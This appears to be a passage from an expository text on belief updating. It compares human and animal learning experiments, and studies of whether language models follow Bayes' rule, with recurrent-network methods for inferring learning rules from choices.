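Experimental results conflict even on whether people give more weight to bad news or to good news. Barron tested this with money, using 222 participants in London and Berlin. They saw five draws from one of two urns, one with five blue balls and three red, the other with five red and three blue. In two of the three groups, participants would receive £10 if the urn was the mostly blue one and £0.10 if it wasn't, so a blue ball was good news and a red ball was equally strong bad news. In the third group, participants would receive £0.10 whichever urn it was.

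Barron allowed good and bad news to have separate exponents in Grether's rule:

$$\ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}}{1-\pi_{t+1}}=a\,\ln\frac{\pi_t}{1-\pi_t}+\begin{cases}+\,b_{\text{good}}\ln\frac{5}{3}&\text{after a blue ball}\\[2pt]-\,b_{\text{bad}}\ln\frac{5}{3}&\text{after a red ball}\end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the participant's stated probability, after $t$ draws, that the urn is the mostly blue one. In Barron's preferred estimates, $b_{\text{good}}$ was 1.02 and $b_{\text{bad}}$ was 1.12 in one of the £10 groups, and they were 1.14 and 1.11 in the other. None of these estimates differs reliably from 1, and the two coefficients don't differ reliably from each other in either group. The experiment could have missed an asymmetry of about a tenth, but a person who gave bad news twice the weight of good news would have been very unlike the average participant, and Barron found no sizeable group of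 such people.

The same data show how easily an analyst can find base-rate neglect that isn't there. When Barron used each person's previous answer to predict the next, the estimates of $a$ were between 0.86 and 0.93. This regression can mislead if people differ in how they respond to evidence, because those differences affect both answers. Barron therefore replaced the previous answer with a prediction of it based on the posterior, which depended only on the prior and the draws. The estimates of $a$ rose to between 0.99 and 1.00. The main analysis left out people who often updated in the wrong direction, and any rounds in which others did so, but the results for the full sample were similar.

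Among the other economics studies Barron counted, three found stronger reactions to good news, three found stronger reactions to bad news, and four found no difference, as Barron's own study did. Psychologists largely agree that people favour good news, especially about their own prospects, but Shah and colleagues have argued that flaws in the method could create this result. Garrett and Sharot reply that the bias survives when researchers correct for those flaws.

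Barron found no feature of the experiments that explained why their results disagreed. Results conflict even among studies of beliefs about oneself, where people have a motive to think well of themselves. One of these studies found a bias towards good news when people learned about their looks but not when they learned about their intelligence. The size of the stakes does not seem to explain the disagreement either, since Coutts offered up to \$80 and did not find that the amount mattered. Kuhnen, however, found that investors reacted strongly to bad outcomes when they could lose money, but not when they could only gain.

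Barron also describes how pooled data can show an asymmetry between good and bad news that no individual has. Suppose half the people in a study are tall, nobody knows which group they are in, and each person gets a hint that is right 70% of the time. The tall people follow Bayes' rule exactly, and the short ones ignore every hint. Tall people receive 70% of the "tall" hints and 30% of the "short" ones. An analyst who pools everyone will estimate an exponent of 0.7 for good news ("tall") and 0.3 for bad, although each person treats the two alike. Data from a transplant centre could mislead in the opposite direction. If the surgeons who take the riskiest cases are also the quickest to revise their views, deaths will seem to change the surgeons' beliefs more than successes do, even if no surgeon has a negativity bias.

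## How closely AI systems follow Bayes' rule

Language models are in some ways easier to test than people. An experimenter can show one model the same evidence many times in different orders, and can often read off the exact probability it gives to each possible answer. A language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment from the text so far. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that govern this computation, and they normally stay fixed during a conversation. The model's answers can still change, because the network computes each one from all the text so far, including any new lines. If someone adds to the text that slot machine B has paid out three times, the model becomes more likely to answer "B" when asked which machine to play. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's memory state is the text together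 with whatever the network computes from it.

We have good reason to expect in-context learning to resemble Bayesian updating. Suppose half the coin-toss records in the training text come from coins that land heads 80% of the time, and half from coins that do so 20% of the time. After one head, the posterior probability of the first kind of coin is 0.8, so the best prediction for another head is $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$. A network that has learned to predict such records well will give a probability of about 0.68, although nobody programmed it to use Bayes' rule. Some researchers think this happens with text in general, so that the model implicitly infers what kind of source produced the text and uses that to predict what comes next. Its predictions could follow this pattern whether or not anyone can decode a posterior from its internal activity.

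### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this idea using a property of Bayes' rule. A Bayesian's expected next belief equals its present belief. If it expected the next piece of evidence to raise its belief on balance, it should have raised the belief already. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. For a hypothesis $h$ and possible evidence $e$, the proof takes one line:

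$$\sum_e P(e)\,P(h\mid e)=\sum_e P(e\mid h)\,P(h)=P(h)$$

In the earlier example of a disease that 1% of patients have, a positive test raises the probability of disease to 7.5% and a negative one lowers it to 0.2%. Since 10.7% of tests are positive, the average belief after the test is still 1%.

The property holds only when the average uses the agent's own probabilities for the evidence. It also applies only to beliefs about facts that don't change. For example, after Wu and colleagues' forager empties a box, it can expect to grow more confident that the box holds food, because new food may appear.

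Falck and colleagues gave models a list of data and let them continue it, so the new data followed the models' own predictions. If a model follows Bayes' rule, its prediction for a later item, averaged over many continuations, should equal its prediction for the first new item. In one experiment, the list held 50 0s and 1s, with the chance of a 1 set at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The models included Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Over 25 further outcomes, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian model, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100, they left that range more often. When the data came from a normal distribution, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on written records of patients' symptoms and diseases.

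Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. More precisely, the models they tested did not behave like a Bayesian who assumes that the order of the data is irrelevant. A model trained on many lists whose contents change partway through might reasonably predict that a new list will change too. A small chance of error at each step can also become a large one over a long continuation. As Falck and colleagues point out, a model with probability $p$ of going wrong at each step has probability $1-(1-p)^m$ of going wrong at least once in $m$ steps. With $p=0.01$ and $m=100$, that is 63%.

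Passing the test doesn't prove that an agent is Bayesian either. Suppose the delta-rule agent with a rate of 0.3 currently puts the chance of success at 0.65. A success would raise its estimate to 0.755, and a failure would lower it to 0.455. Weighted by the agent's own probabilities, the average is $0.65\times0.755+0.35\times0.455=0.65$, so it passes despite its recency bias. Falck and colleagues' third check could detect such an agent. They measured whether a model's uncertainty about the underlying probability shrank as the list got longer, as a Bayesian's would. The delta-rule agent's uncertainty would stop shrinking, because it keeps forgetting old data. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 became more certain too slowly, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

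In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, two small open models, to answer the same question repeatedly, with all the earlier answers in view. In their main example, the average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Adding five answers that the model had given separately to the same question largely removed the drift. But a model that only copied the mix of earlier answers would also settle, so stability is weak evidence of Bayesian updating. The model's own answers also contain no new information about the world, so the experiment doesn't show how the model responds to evidence.

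### Entrenchment and overreaction

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, a technique called chain of thought. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this reasoning moves a model's beliefs in a predictable direction. The researchers used six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on questions about future events, contested opinions from an online forum, and decisions on whether to accept research papers. Another model read the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. The researchers then regressed each change in belief on the belief before it. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, a pattern the researchers call entrenchment.

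The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt that used chain of thought. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. With a slope of 0.1, a model that starts at 0.8 moves on average 0.06 further upwards in one reasoning step than a model that starts at 0.2. Telling the models to think critically hardly helped. In forecasting, more entrenched models also made less accurate predictions.

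A model can follow Bayes' rule and still show a positive slope, because here the evidence comes from the world and not from the model's own predictions. Suppose a model gives a probability of 60% to events that happen 80% of the time, and 40% to events that happen 20% of the time. Good evidence will tend to push the first belief up and the second down, even if the model updates perfectly. The slope is then positive because the initial forecasts were too cautious. However, the models that He and colleagues tested were mostly thinking further about information they already had. If caution were the whole explanation, further thought ought to improve their forecasts, so the link between entrenchment and worse forecasts counts against that explanation.

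Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, found the opposite error in all five models they tested, which overreacted to new data. The models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the best protein, molecule or reaction conditions among many candidates. In each of ten rounds, a model chose a small batch of experiments and received the results. Another model read its reasoning and estimated how likely the first model thought each ingredient was to belong to the best candidate. Akke and colleagues tested for overreaction using both He and colleagues' regression and the measure of excess movement that Augenblick and colleagues had used on markets. Beliefs moved about three times as much in the first update as in later ones.

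Random error in measuring beliefs can make even a perfect Bayesian look as if it overreacts. If one measurement of a belief is too high, the next will probably be lower, and the usual regression will show a false reversal. Akke and colleagues simulated a Bayesian whose beliefs they measured with noise. The usual regression gave a slope of −0.035, and their corrected version gave 0.002. The language models still overreacted after this correction. Independent measurement errors push the slope down, so they also cannot explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found.

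A Bayesian with overconfident opinions about chemistry would also reverse many of them once results arrived. One version of Akke and colleagues' experiment partly tests this explanation. It replaced the chemicals with unrelated labels such as animals and trees, so the models had no chemical knowledge to be overconfident about, but they still overreacted. Models may well both become entrenched when they reason without new evidence and overreact when results arrive.

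### Calculating a posterior on request

Current models can do much better when a problem supplies everything needed to apply Bayes' rule. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models on invented classes of protein, with made-up properties and experiments that could not have appeared in their training data. Each model received a prior and had to update it as results came in. Without reasoning, models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed the posterior exactly and remained consistent over more than ten pieces of data. When they could also write and run code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

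These results show that a model can do Bayesian statistics very well when asked, but not that it will use Bayes' rule when choosing a chemical reaction, where nobody has specified how probable each result would be under each hypothesis. Akke and colleagues' models also reasoned before answering, yet they overreacted.

The order of evidence and questions also affects language models. In an experiment in *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a language model estimated an unknown function from observations that arrived one at a time. Its final beliefs could depend on the order of the observations, while a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model for this task, ended in the same state regardless of order. This difference alone doesn't establish that the language model gives too much weight to recent observations, because giving too much weight to early ones would also make order matter.

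In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), the order of the questions affected models' answers even though the evidence was the same. Models judged whether a man or a woman was the doctor in a story, before and after learning which of them had performed surgery. All 210 posteriors that Claude reported were exactly 1.00 with one order of questions, but the median was 0.95 with another. Asking a model for its prior and likelihoods may therefore change its posterior.

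Models can also favour evidence that agrees with what they already accept. *DERELAB* (2026) reports a significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning task. Extended reasoning almost removed the bias in Qwen3-32B on one task. That result fits Filbry and colleagues' finding that reasoning helps, but contrasts with the entrenchment that He and colleagues observed during reasoning. Reasoning may help most when a problem has definite rules to apply.

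Some researchers have instead trained models to update better. According to He and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues found that language models did not follow Bayes' rule when updating their beliefs about a user's preferences over several rounds of interaction. In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*, Qiu and colleagues trained models to imitate the predictions of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Such training can make a model's answers more Bayesian without giving it an explicit posterior, because the model only has to reproduce the predictions.

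Kim and colleagues trained models to make their early answers consistent with their later ones. This greatly reduced the drift but had a mixed effect on calibration, which they measured as the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For Llama 3.1, the gap was smaller on all three question sets when the trained model's prompt included five of its own sample answers than when they asked the original model directly. With only one sample answer, the gap was larger on two of the three.

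### Good and bad outcomes

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) studied whether a model learns equally from good and bad outcomes (*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*). They had Claude 1.3, an early model, choose between two slot machines in each of four imaginary casinos. Each play paid either 50 cents or nothing, and Claude made 96 choices in each of 50 runs. They then fitted a delta rule to these choices, with separate learning rates for outcomes better and worse than expected.

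The rates were 0.87 for good surprises and 0.10 for bad ones. If an agent with these rates expects 25 cents from a machine and wins 50, its estimate rises to about 47 cents. It would then take six losses in a row to bring the estimate back below 25. People playing the same game showed a similar but weaker imbalance. This imbalance is the opposite of the negativity bias that Chan and colleagues suspected in transplant centres.

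In further experiments, Claude also saw what the machine it had not chosen would have paid. It learned more from bad surprises than good ones about that machine, so its updating favoured its own choices. When it read about plays someone else had made, a single learning rate for good and bad surprises fitted best.

Schubert and colleagues also trained small networks to earn as much as possible in these games. Such networks should come close to the best Bayesian strategy, and they showed the same patterns. Schubert and colleagues conclude that unequal updating can be rational. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, gives a reason to doubt that the updating was unequal. Godara fitted separate learning rates to a simulated agent that followed Bayes' rule exactly, and the fitted rates still showed a bias towards good news and towards confirming evidence. A Bayesian agent's updates shrink over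 time, so it switches between machines less often than an agent with a constant learning rate. A biased agent also switches less, so when a model allows only constant rates, biased rates are what fit the reduced switching.

This criticism fits Schubert and colleagues' trained networks particularly well, because near-Bayesian agents are the ones that should produce such a false bias. It is less clear whether the criticism can explain rates as far apart as 0.87 and 0.10. An analyst could test this by fitting Claude's choices with a delta rule whose rates are unequal but decline over time.

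Fitting a delta rule with a constant learning rate also cannot show that an agent discounts old outcomes, because every such rule discounts them. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports delta-rule fits to language models' choices between two options. Typical learning rates were between 0.09 and 0.22 when the options were equally good, and between 0.17 and 0.33 when they were not. At a rate of 0.2, an outcome from five trials earlier has about a third of the weight of the newest one. To test whether the models discount old outcomes, the analyst has to compare the delta rule with a rule that can give all outcomes equal weight.

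*OptimismBench* (2026) compares how 16 models judge the probabilities of good and bad outcomes. Fourteen leaned towards optimism, and only Anthropic's frontier models leaned towards pessimism. This doesn't show that the fourteen learn more from good news than from bad, because an optimistic prior could produce the same result in a model that responds equally to both.

### Written memories that keep several hypotheses

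Agents built on language models often work on tasks too long to fit in their context, so many of them write notes to an external memory. *Belief Memory* explains how a note that records no uncertainty can perpetuate a mistake. Suppose an agent calls an online service three times and each request times out. It writes down that the service has failed and, because of that note, stops using it. If the service was only busy, the agent will never find out, because it won't try again.

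Suppose there was a 20% chance that the service was permanently down, and that otherwise each request times out half the time. After three timeouts, the posterior probability that it is down is two thirds, so another request still has a one-in-six chance of success. If a success would save an hour and a failed attempt takes a minute, the agent should try again. An agent whose note records only the likelier explanation, that the service is down, can't make this calculation. To benefit from remembering the uncertainty, the agent must also be willing to act on a possibility it considers unlikely.

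*Belief Memory* proposes storing several possible conclusions, each with a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the evidence supports it. New support of strength $\Delta$ raises this number from $p$ to $1-(1-p)(1-\Delta)$, up to a limit of 0.99. The agent sees the competing conclusions and their numbers when it consults its memory.

The table compares this design with two others. ReadAgent keeps condensed versions of what the agent has read, and Mem0 extracts facts and retrieves them when they seem relevant. LoCoMo tests memory for long conversations and gives a score out of 100 for how much the agent's answers overlap with the correct ones. ALFWorld is a text-based simulation of household tasks. The LoCoMo figures are for agents using GPT-4o mini, and the last two rows for ALFWorld are for agents using half of the available memories.

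| Memory | LoCoMo score | ALFWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| ReadAgent | 9.2 | 54.0% |
| Mem0 | 35.2 | 39.8% |
| Belief Memory with single conclusions | 22.6 | 28.7% |
| Belief Memory | 42.4 | 59.9% |

An agent with no memory completed 22.4% of the ALFWorld tasks. Removing the alternative conclusions from Belief Memory halved its success, but this comparison probably exaggerates their value. ReadAgent, which keeps no probabilities, did far better on ALFWorld than the reduced system, so the reduced system is a poor example of what a memory without probabilities can do. Mem0's developers report a LoCoMo score of 41.0, which would leave Belief Memory only slightly ahead. More direct evidence comes from a test in which the researchers planted false conclusions in memory. Belief Memory corrected nearly twice as many of them as a memory that stored only single conclusions.

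The numbers in this memory are not posteriors. They need not sum to one, and a single contradictory observation cuts a conclusion's number to 0.25, however much support it had before, while the rival conclusion enters at 0.7 or higher. After ten observations in favour of one conclusion followed by one in favour of another, the second therefore has the higher number, whereas a Bayesian who considered the observations equally informative would strongly prefer the first. This design gives the system a severe recency bias, unless the facts it records really do change that abruptly. The system still outperformed the other memories on average.

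In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a system that stores claims about a user in words instead of numbers. Each claim comes with the evidence for it, the situations it covers, and whether it still holds. For example, the system can record that a request for oat milk applied to one delivery only. It scored higher than other memory systems on two tests of personal assistance, and on tasks that required using tools, it did better than giving the agent the full history. The system rewrites its notes from the stored record of interactions for each new request, so it can reconsider old evidence that its latest beliefs leave out. Sarnoff's participants could do the same because they could see all the cards drawn so far.

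### Stated beliefs and actions

The beliefs a language model expresses may differ from those an observer infers from its actions. Akke and colleagues compared beliefs expressed in models' reasoning with beliefs estimated from the experiments the models chose. They treated an ingredient that appeared often in a batch as one the model favoured. Across more than 670,000 pairs of estimates, the correlation was 0.76, and both kinds of estimate showed overreaction.

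The agreement is substantial, but the two measurements were not fully independent, because the model that rated the stated beliefs was given the chosen experiments as well as the reasoning. Akke and colleagues reply that the model often assigned considerable probability to ingredients that had not been chosen, so it was not simply inferring the beliefs from the choices.

The models' statements about their own exploration were much less reliable. They mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning, yet their choices stayed close to experiments they had already seen. How strongly a model said it intended to explore did not correlate with how novel its choices were. Akke and colleagues attribute this to a lack of ability, because telling the models to explore did not help. When they removed the list of past results and let the models learn from the data only through a statistical tool, the models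 chose more uncertain candidates and their choices better matched their stated intentions. An observer who saw only the original choices could easily have concluded that the models were confident about the untested candidates, when they were poor at finding the informative ones.

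## What networks fitted to choices show about recent and bad outcomes

In Akke and colleagues' experiments, language models' stated intentions to explore did not match their choices, and animals cannot state their intentions. An observer of either has to rely on choices. Laboratory games are much better for this than liver records because a person, monkey or mouse chooses between a few options hundreds or thousands of times and sees each outcome immediately. The experimenter records every choice and outcome.

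Researchers fit recurrent networks to such records. As in inverse online learning, the network updates a memory after every trial, and the researchers adjust the network to make the agent's actual choices as probable as possible. They can't tell from its weights how it uses the past, so they have to run experiments on it.

### Measuring recency and the reaction to bad outcomes

To measure how quickly the influence of an outcome fades, the observer runs the fitted network on the agent's record and regresses the network's memory on the reward one trial back, two trials back and so on. The coefficients for the four most recent rewards would be 0.30, 0.21, 0.15 and 0.10 for a delta-rule agent with a learning rate of 0.3, and all the same for an agent that weighted all outcomes equally. A decline is evidence of a recency bias only if it is steeper than Bayes' rule implies for that task.

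The regression can mislead when successive rewards are similar. If an option's payoff drifts slowly, a memory that holds only the latest reward will still correlate with the reward five trials earlier. Including the rewards at all delays in one regression reduces this problem. The observer can also manipulate the memory directly, by giving one copy of the network a long run of low rewards and another a long run of high ones. The observer then gives both copies identical rewards and counts how many trials pass before they respond alike. This shows what the network's memory does, although the animal's memory may work differently.

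To compare reactions to good and bad outcomes, the observer can plot how each outcome changes the agent's preference. With two options, A and B, the preference and its change are

$$L_t=\ln\frac{P_t(A)}{P_t(B)},\qquad \Delta L_t=L_{t+1}-L_t$$

$L_t$ is zero when the agent is indifferent and positive when it favours A. Each trial gives one point, with $L_t$ on the horizontal axis, $\Delta L_t$ on the vertical axis, and a colour for the choice and outcome. The plot shows how far a reward and a failure each move the agent from the same starting preference. If every rewarded choice of A moves the preference a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards some level $L^*$, the points for those trials lie on the line $\Delta L=\alpha(L^*-L)$, whose slope gives the learning rate. If they lie on a curve, the learning rate depends on the agent's current preference.

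### Tiny networks for individual animals

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, drew such plots for networks small enough to understand. They fitted a separate network to each monkey, rat and mouse. In the simplest of the animals' three tasks, one of two options gave a reward more often than the other, and the better option changed without warning.

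Networks with one to four units predicted the animals' choices better than more than 30 classical models, including ideal Bayesian observers, which are given the structure of the task and compute exact inferences from every outcome. A one- or two-unit network has 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, compared with 2 to 10 for a classical model, so Ji-An and colleagues scored all the models on trials they had not used for fitting. Larger networks did no better, so the animals' choices seem to depend on only a few summaries of the past.

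The failure of the ideal observers is good evidence that the animals did not apply Bayes' rule to a correct model of the task. The preference plots allow a more detailed comparison. In the monkeys' task, the better option gave a reward 70% of the time and the worse one 30%. If we ignore the swaps for simplicity, a Bayesian agent that knows these figures but thinks A has a 50% chance of being the better option will raise that to 70% after a reward from A. If it starts at 10%, the same reward raises this to 21%, a smaller change, because the agent was nearly sure that A was the worse option.

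A delta-rule agent does the reverse. With a learning rate of 0.3, a reward raises its estimate for A by 0.15 if the estimate was 0.5, but by 0.27 if it was 0.1. The Bayesian agent treats a failure of A like a success of B, since either would lower the 50% to 30%, whereas the delta-rule agent learns nothing about B when A fails.

The plot for one monkey looked much more like that of a one-variable delta-rule model than that of a Bayesian. Unexpected rewards changed the monkey's preference a lot, and the failure of one option did not have the same effect as a reward from the other. Failures moved the monkey towards indifference whichever option it preferred, so when an option it disliked failed, it became slightly more willing to choose that option again. No single learning rate for bad outcomes can summarise this reaction, because its direction depends on what the monkey already preferred.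 The lines in the plot were also curved, so the size of the reaction depended on the preference too.

In a two-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices, the value of the chosen option unexpectedly drifted towards the value of the other option after a failure, rather than towards zero. If the monkey valued A at 0.8 and B at 0.4, a failure of A would pull A's value towards 0.4. Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to a classical model, which then predicted the monkey's choices better than models with ordinary forgetting and nearly as well as the network. Because the drift also improved the predictions of a simple equation, it is much less likely to be an accident of how the network was trained.

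To test whether the method could identify a Bayesian agent, they also simulated Bayesian and reward-learning agents in two of the tasks and fitted the same kind of network to each. The networks predicted the simulated choices as well as the models that generated them, and the best network had as many memory variables as the agent that produced the data. The networks could therefore represent a Bayesian agent, so an inability to do so does not explain why the monkey's plot looked un-Bayesian.

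Researchers can also apply the plots to AI systems. Ji-An and colleagues trained a large recurrent network to maximize reward in a task where each choice led to one of two intermediate states, which gave rewards with different probabilities. The network's preferences changed almost as a Bayesian agent's would, and differently from those of animals in the same task. But how a given preference changed also depended slightly on earlier history, so the network's memory was close to a Bayesian posterior, though not exactly one.

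Such measurements need a lot of data, because the tiny networks outperformed classical models only with at least 500 to 3,000 trials per animal and did worse with fewer. To need less data, Ji-An and colleagues used knowledge distillation. They trained a large network on all the animals together, then trained a tiny one to match its predicted probabilities for a single animal. A predicted 0.8 probability of choosing A is more informative than the choice alone, so the tiny network can learn from fewer trials. For a representative mouse in one task, 350 trials were enough, compared with 3,000 without distillation. But the large network also learned from the other mice, so some of what looks like one mouse's habits may come from the others.

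Distillation made it possible to study people, who typically complete only 150 to 200 trials. In three human tasks, the best networks had 5 to 20 units. These tasks had more options or more complicated rewards than the animals' tasks, so the larger number doesn't show that people keep richer memories than monkeys do.

### Why a better updating function was not enough

If a classical model predicts badly, its updating function may have the wrong shape, or the agent may remember things the model leaves out. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* separates these possibilities. Eckstein and colleagues had 862 people choose repeatedly among four options. Each option paid between 1 and 100 points, and the payoffs drifted up and down independently over 150 trials. The researchers started with the best classical model they could find, replaced one part at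 a time with a neural network, and tested each version on people whose choices they had not used to fit it.

| Model | What it can use to update its values | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best classical model | The old value of the chosen option and its reward, combined by a delta rule | 60.6% |
| Free updating function | The same two numbers, combined in any way | 60.8% |
| Free function with context | The values of the other options as well | 65.4% |
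| Free memory (Memory-ANN) | The reward and a separate memory of past rewards | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted recurrent network | Anything it can compute from past choices and rewards | 68.3% |

Every model in the table can also represent a tendency to repeat choices, and models further down do so more flexibly. The accuracy figures are geometric averages of the probability a model gave to the option the person chose, not the share of choices it guessed correctly. A model that gave one chosen option a probability of 0.9 and another 0.4 would score 60%, and a model that guessed at random would score 25%.

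The second row is the most informative. That model could have learned that people react more strongly to losses than to gains in value, ignore small surprises, or follow any other rule based on the old value and the new reward. It gained only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and the function it learned was nearly the same straight line as the delta rule. The delta rule was therefore already about as good as any updating function could be, given the information the model stored.

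Such a model can reach the same value after different reward histories. Suppose a delta-rule agent with a learning rate of 0.5 starts at 50. Rewards of 30 and then 70 take its value to 40 and then 55. Rewards of 70 and then 50 take it to 60 and then 55. Payoffs rose in the first case and fell in the second, but the agent has to respond identically to both, whatever function it applies to the value next. A person who responds differently must have remembered something besides this value.

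Memory-ANN can store information other than option values because its memory is separate from the values that drive choice. Its memory of rewards changes how it converts the next reward into a value, but does not itself favor any option. Memory-ANN predicted choices as well as the unrestricted network did, even though it had to process rewards and choices separately. The classical model therefore failed mainly because of what it stored in memory.

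Some of the improvement probably came from better memory for past choices rather than outcomes. People often picked the same option many times in a row, or tried all four in turn, and Memory-ANN reproduced these patterns best. Another part may reflect differences between people. A network with a rich memory can infer from someone's early choices what kind of player they are and adjust its later predictions, without representing any learning by that person. Eckstein and colleagues report further analyses in which these differences did not explain their main results, but they accept that the differences may have contributed.

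A memory richer than the classical model's single value per option is also not evidence against a posterior, because a Bayesian in this task would need both an estimate and a measure of uncertainty for each option. We can only tell whether people's memory resembled a posterior by examining what it contained.

### Long memories and a liking for rising rewards

Eckstein and colleagues reduced Memory-ANN's reward memory to its main dimensions of variation and related each one to the rewards at every delay. Some dimensions reflected only the last few rewards, while others reflected the whole history and could therefore indicate how high rewards had been overall. The researchers also manipulated the memory by feeding the network 150 identical rewards and then switching to a different one. The value the network gave the new reward depended heavily on the rewards before the switch, and this effect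 took up to several dozen trials to disappear.

The largest dimension controlled how sensitive the model was to the size of a reward. When this dimension was high, people were more likely to repeat a choice after a large reward and to abandon it after a small one. It also predicted how quickly they responded, although the network was fitted without response times. That makes it more likely that the dimension corresponds to something in people and is not just a convenient way of fitting their choices.

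The strongest evidence against a running average came from people's choices. Eckstein and colleagues found that after someone had chosen the same option twice in a row, they were more likely to choose it a third time if the first of the two rewards had been lower, for a given second reward. A running average predicts the opposite. With a rate of 0.5 and a starting value of 50, rewards of 40 and then 60 produce a value of 52.5, while rewards of 80 and then 60 produce 62.5. People preferred the option that had risen from 40 to 60, as if they expected the rise to continue. The model with a free updating function didn't learn this pattern, although it could have done so by letting a high old value reduce the new one.

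Bayes' rule does not recommend this preference either, given how the game worked. Payoffs had no momentum. Each option's average drifted at random, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points per trial and a slight pull towards 50, and individual rewards varied around that average with a standard deviation of 4. A Bayesian who knew this and kept choosing the same option would give the latest reward about half the weight in its next estimate, and the one before it about a quarter. Heavy reliance on recent rewards was therefore correct in this task, but the earlier reward should have counted in the option's favour. (A person who believed that payoffs follow trends could still be a Bayesian with a misspecified model.)

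Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, analysed the same human data with a system called DataDIVER. It uses a language model to write and revise short programs that predict choices, and selects programs that are accurate and simple. In the resulting account, the latest reward completely replaces the old value of the chosen option. The values of the other three options drift towards an average of recent rewards, whichever option those rewards came from.

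Oddly, this account predicts that the latest reward should encourage people to repeat their choice, but all earlier rewards should encourage them to switch, because those rewards raised the values of the alternatives and had no lasting effect on the value of the chosen option. Kasenberg and colleagues found this pattern in a regression on the human choices. By the Bayesian standard, people relied too heavily on the latest reward and weighted the earlier ones in the wrong direction. This is a recency bias, but it differs from a delta rule, in which the influence of earlier rewards fades gradually.

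The two analyses support each other, but they share a dataset and several researchers, so the result needs a test on new participants. Kasenberg and colleagues describe their programs as candidate hypotheses. They also found different programs for other species, such as fruit flies, for which the best-fitting programs changed the learning rate according to how often the fly had recently chosen an option. A bias measured in people playing for points may therefore not apply to flies choosing between odours or to surgeons.

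### Separating fast and slow memories

In an ordinary recurrent network, each unit may mix several kinds of information. *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs* (Miller, Eckstein and colleagues, 2023) describes a network whose training penalizes the information it uses and remembers. Each memory variable has its own update function, and everything that enters the function or passes from one trial to the next goes through a noisy channel. The channel multiplies a number $z$ by $m$ and adds noise with a spread of $\sigma$. Its penalty is zero when $m=0$ and $\sigma=1$, because its output is then pure noise, and grows as the channel carries more information. A parameter $\beta$ sets how much these penalties count relative to prediction accuracy, so training keeps a channel open only if its information improves predictions enough.

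Miller and colleagues tested the design on two simulated agents, and the network reproduced their choices and recovered how their memories worked. The first agent kept a separate value for each of two options, and the network found two memory variables, each changing only when the agent chose the corresponding option. The second agent compared each outcome with a running average of all its rewards. The network again found two variables, one that followed rewards regardless of choice and another that depended on the choice, the reward and the first variable.

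The results for real rats were less definite. For one rat, a network with a high penalty used a single variable that mixed seeking rewards with repeating choices. With a lower penalty, the network added a slower variable that tracked only repetition, and with a still lower one it added a third, much slower variable that altered how the other two updated. The number of variables depends on how much accuracy the researcher gives up for simplicity, so it does not establish how many memories the rat had. Miller and colleagues also warn that the result is not guaranteed to match the animal's real mechanism.

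*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) criticises tiny, hybrid and disentangled networks because they often rely on restrictions that researchers choose in advance, which limits what the networks can discover. The criticism is fair, but it applies less to the comparison of hybrid models, where the restrictions were the hypotheses being tested and an unrestricted network showed how much each one worsened the fit.

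### Mice that learn a task from scratch

In all these games, the agents already understood what to do and only had to keep track of the payoffs. Liu, Geadah and Pillow (2025), in *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks*, studied mice that were still learning the task itself. A pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse earned a reward by turning a wheel to report the correct side. The researchers modeled its decisions with a logistic rule that had two weights, one for the strength of the pattern on either side and one for a general bias to the left or right. A neural network then learned how these weights changed after each trial. Chan and colleagues also combined a simple choice rule with a flexible updating rule.

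Liu and colleagues compared a version of the network that used only the current trial with a recurrent version that could also carry information over from earlier trials. On simulated animals, both recovered rules that used only the current trial, but only the recurrent version recovered a rule that depended on a run of past rewards. The recurrent version also predicted real mice's choices best, ahead of a standard reward-learning rule and an eight-unit version of Ji-An and colleagues' network. The improvement in total log-likelihood was only about 1% but consistent across mice.

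The recurrent network made larger updates when the preceding trials had all been rewarded. The difference was larger after longer runs of rewards, so the mice's learning seemed to depend on more than the last outcome. A mouse would then learn more from a success after several rewards than after several failures, and an observer who assumed a constant learning rate would average over the two cases.

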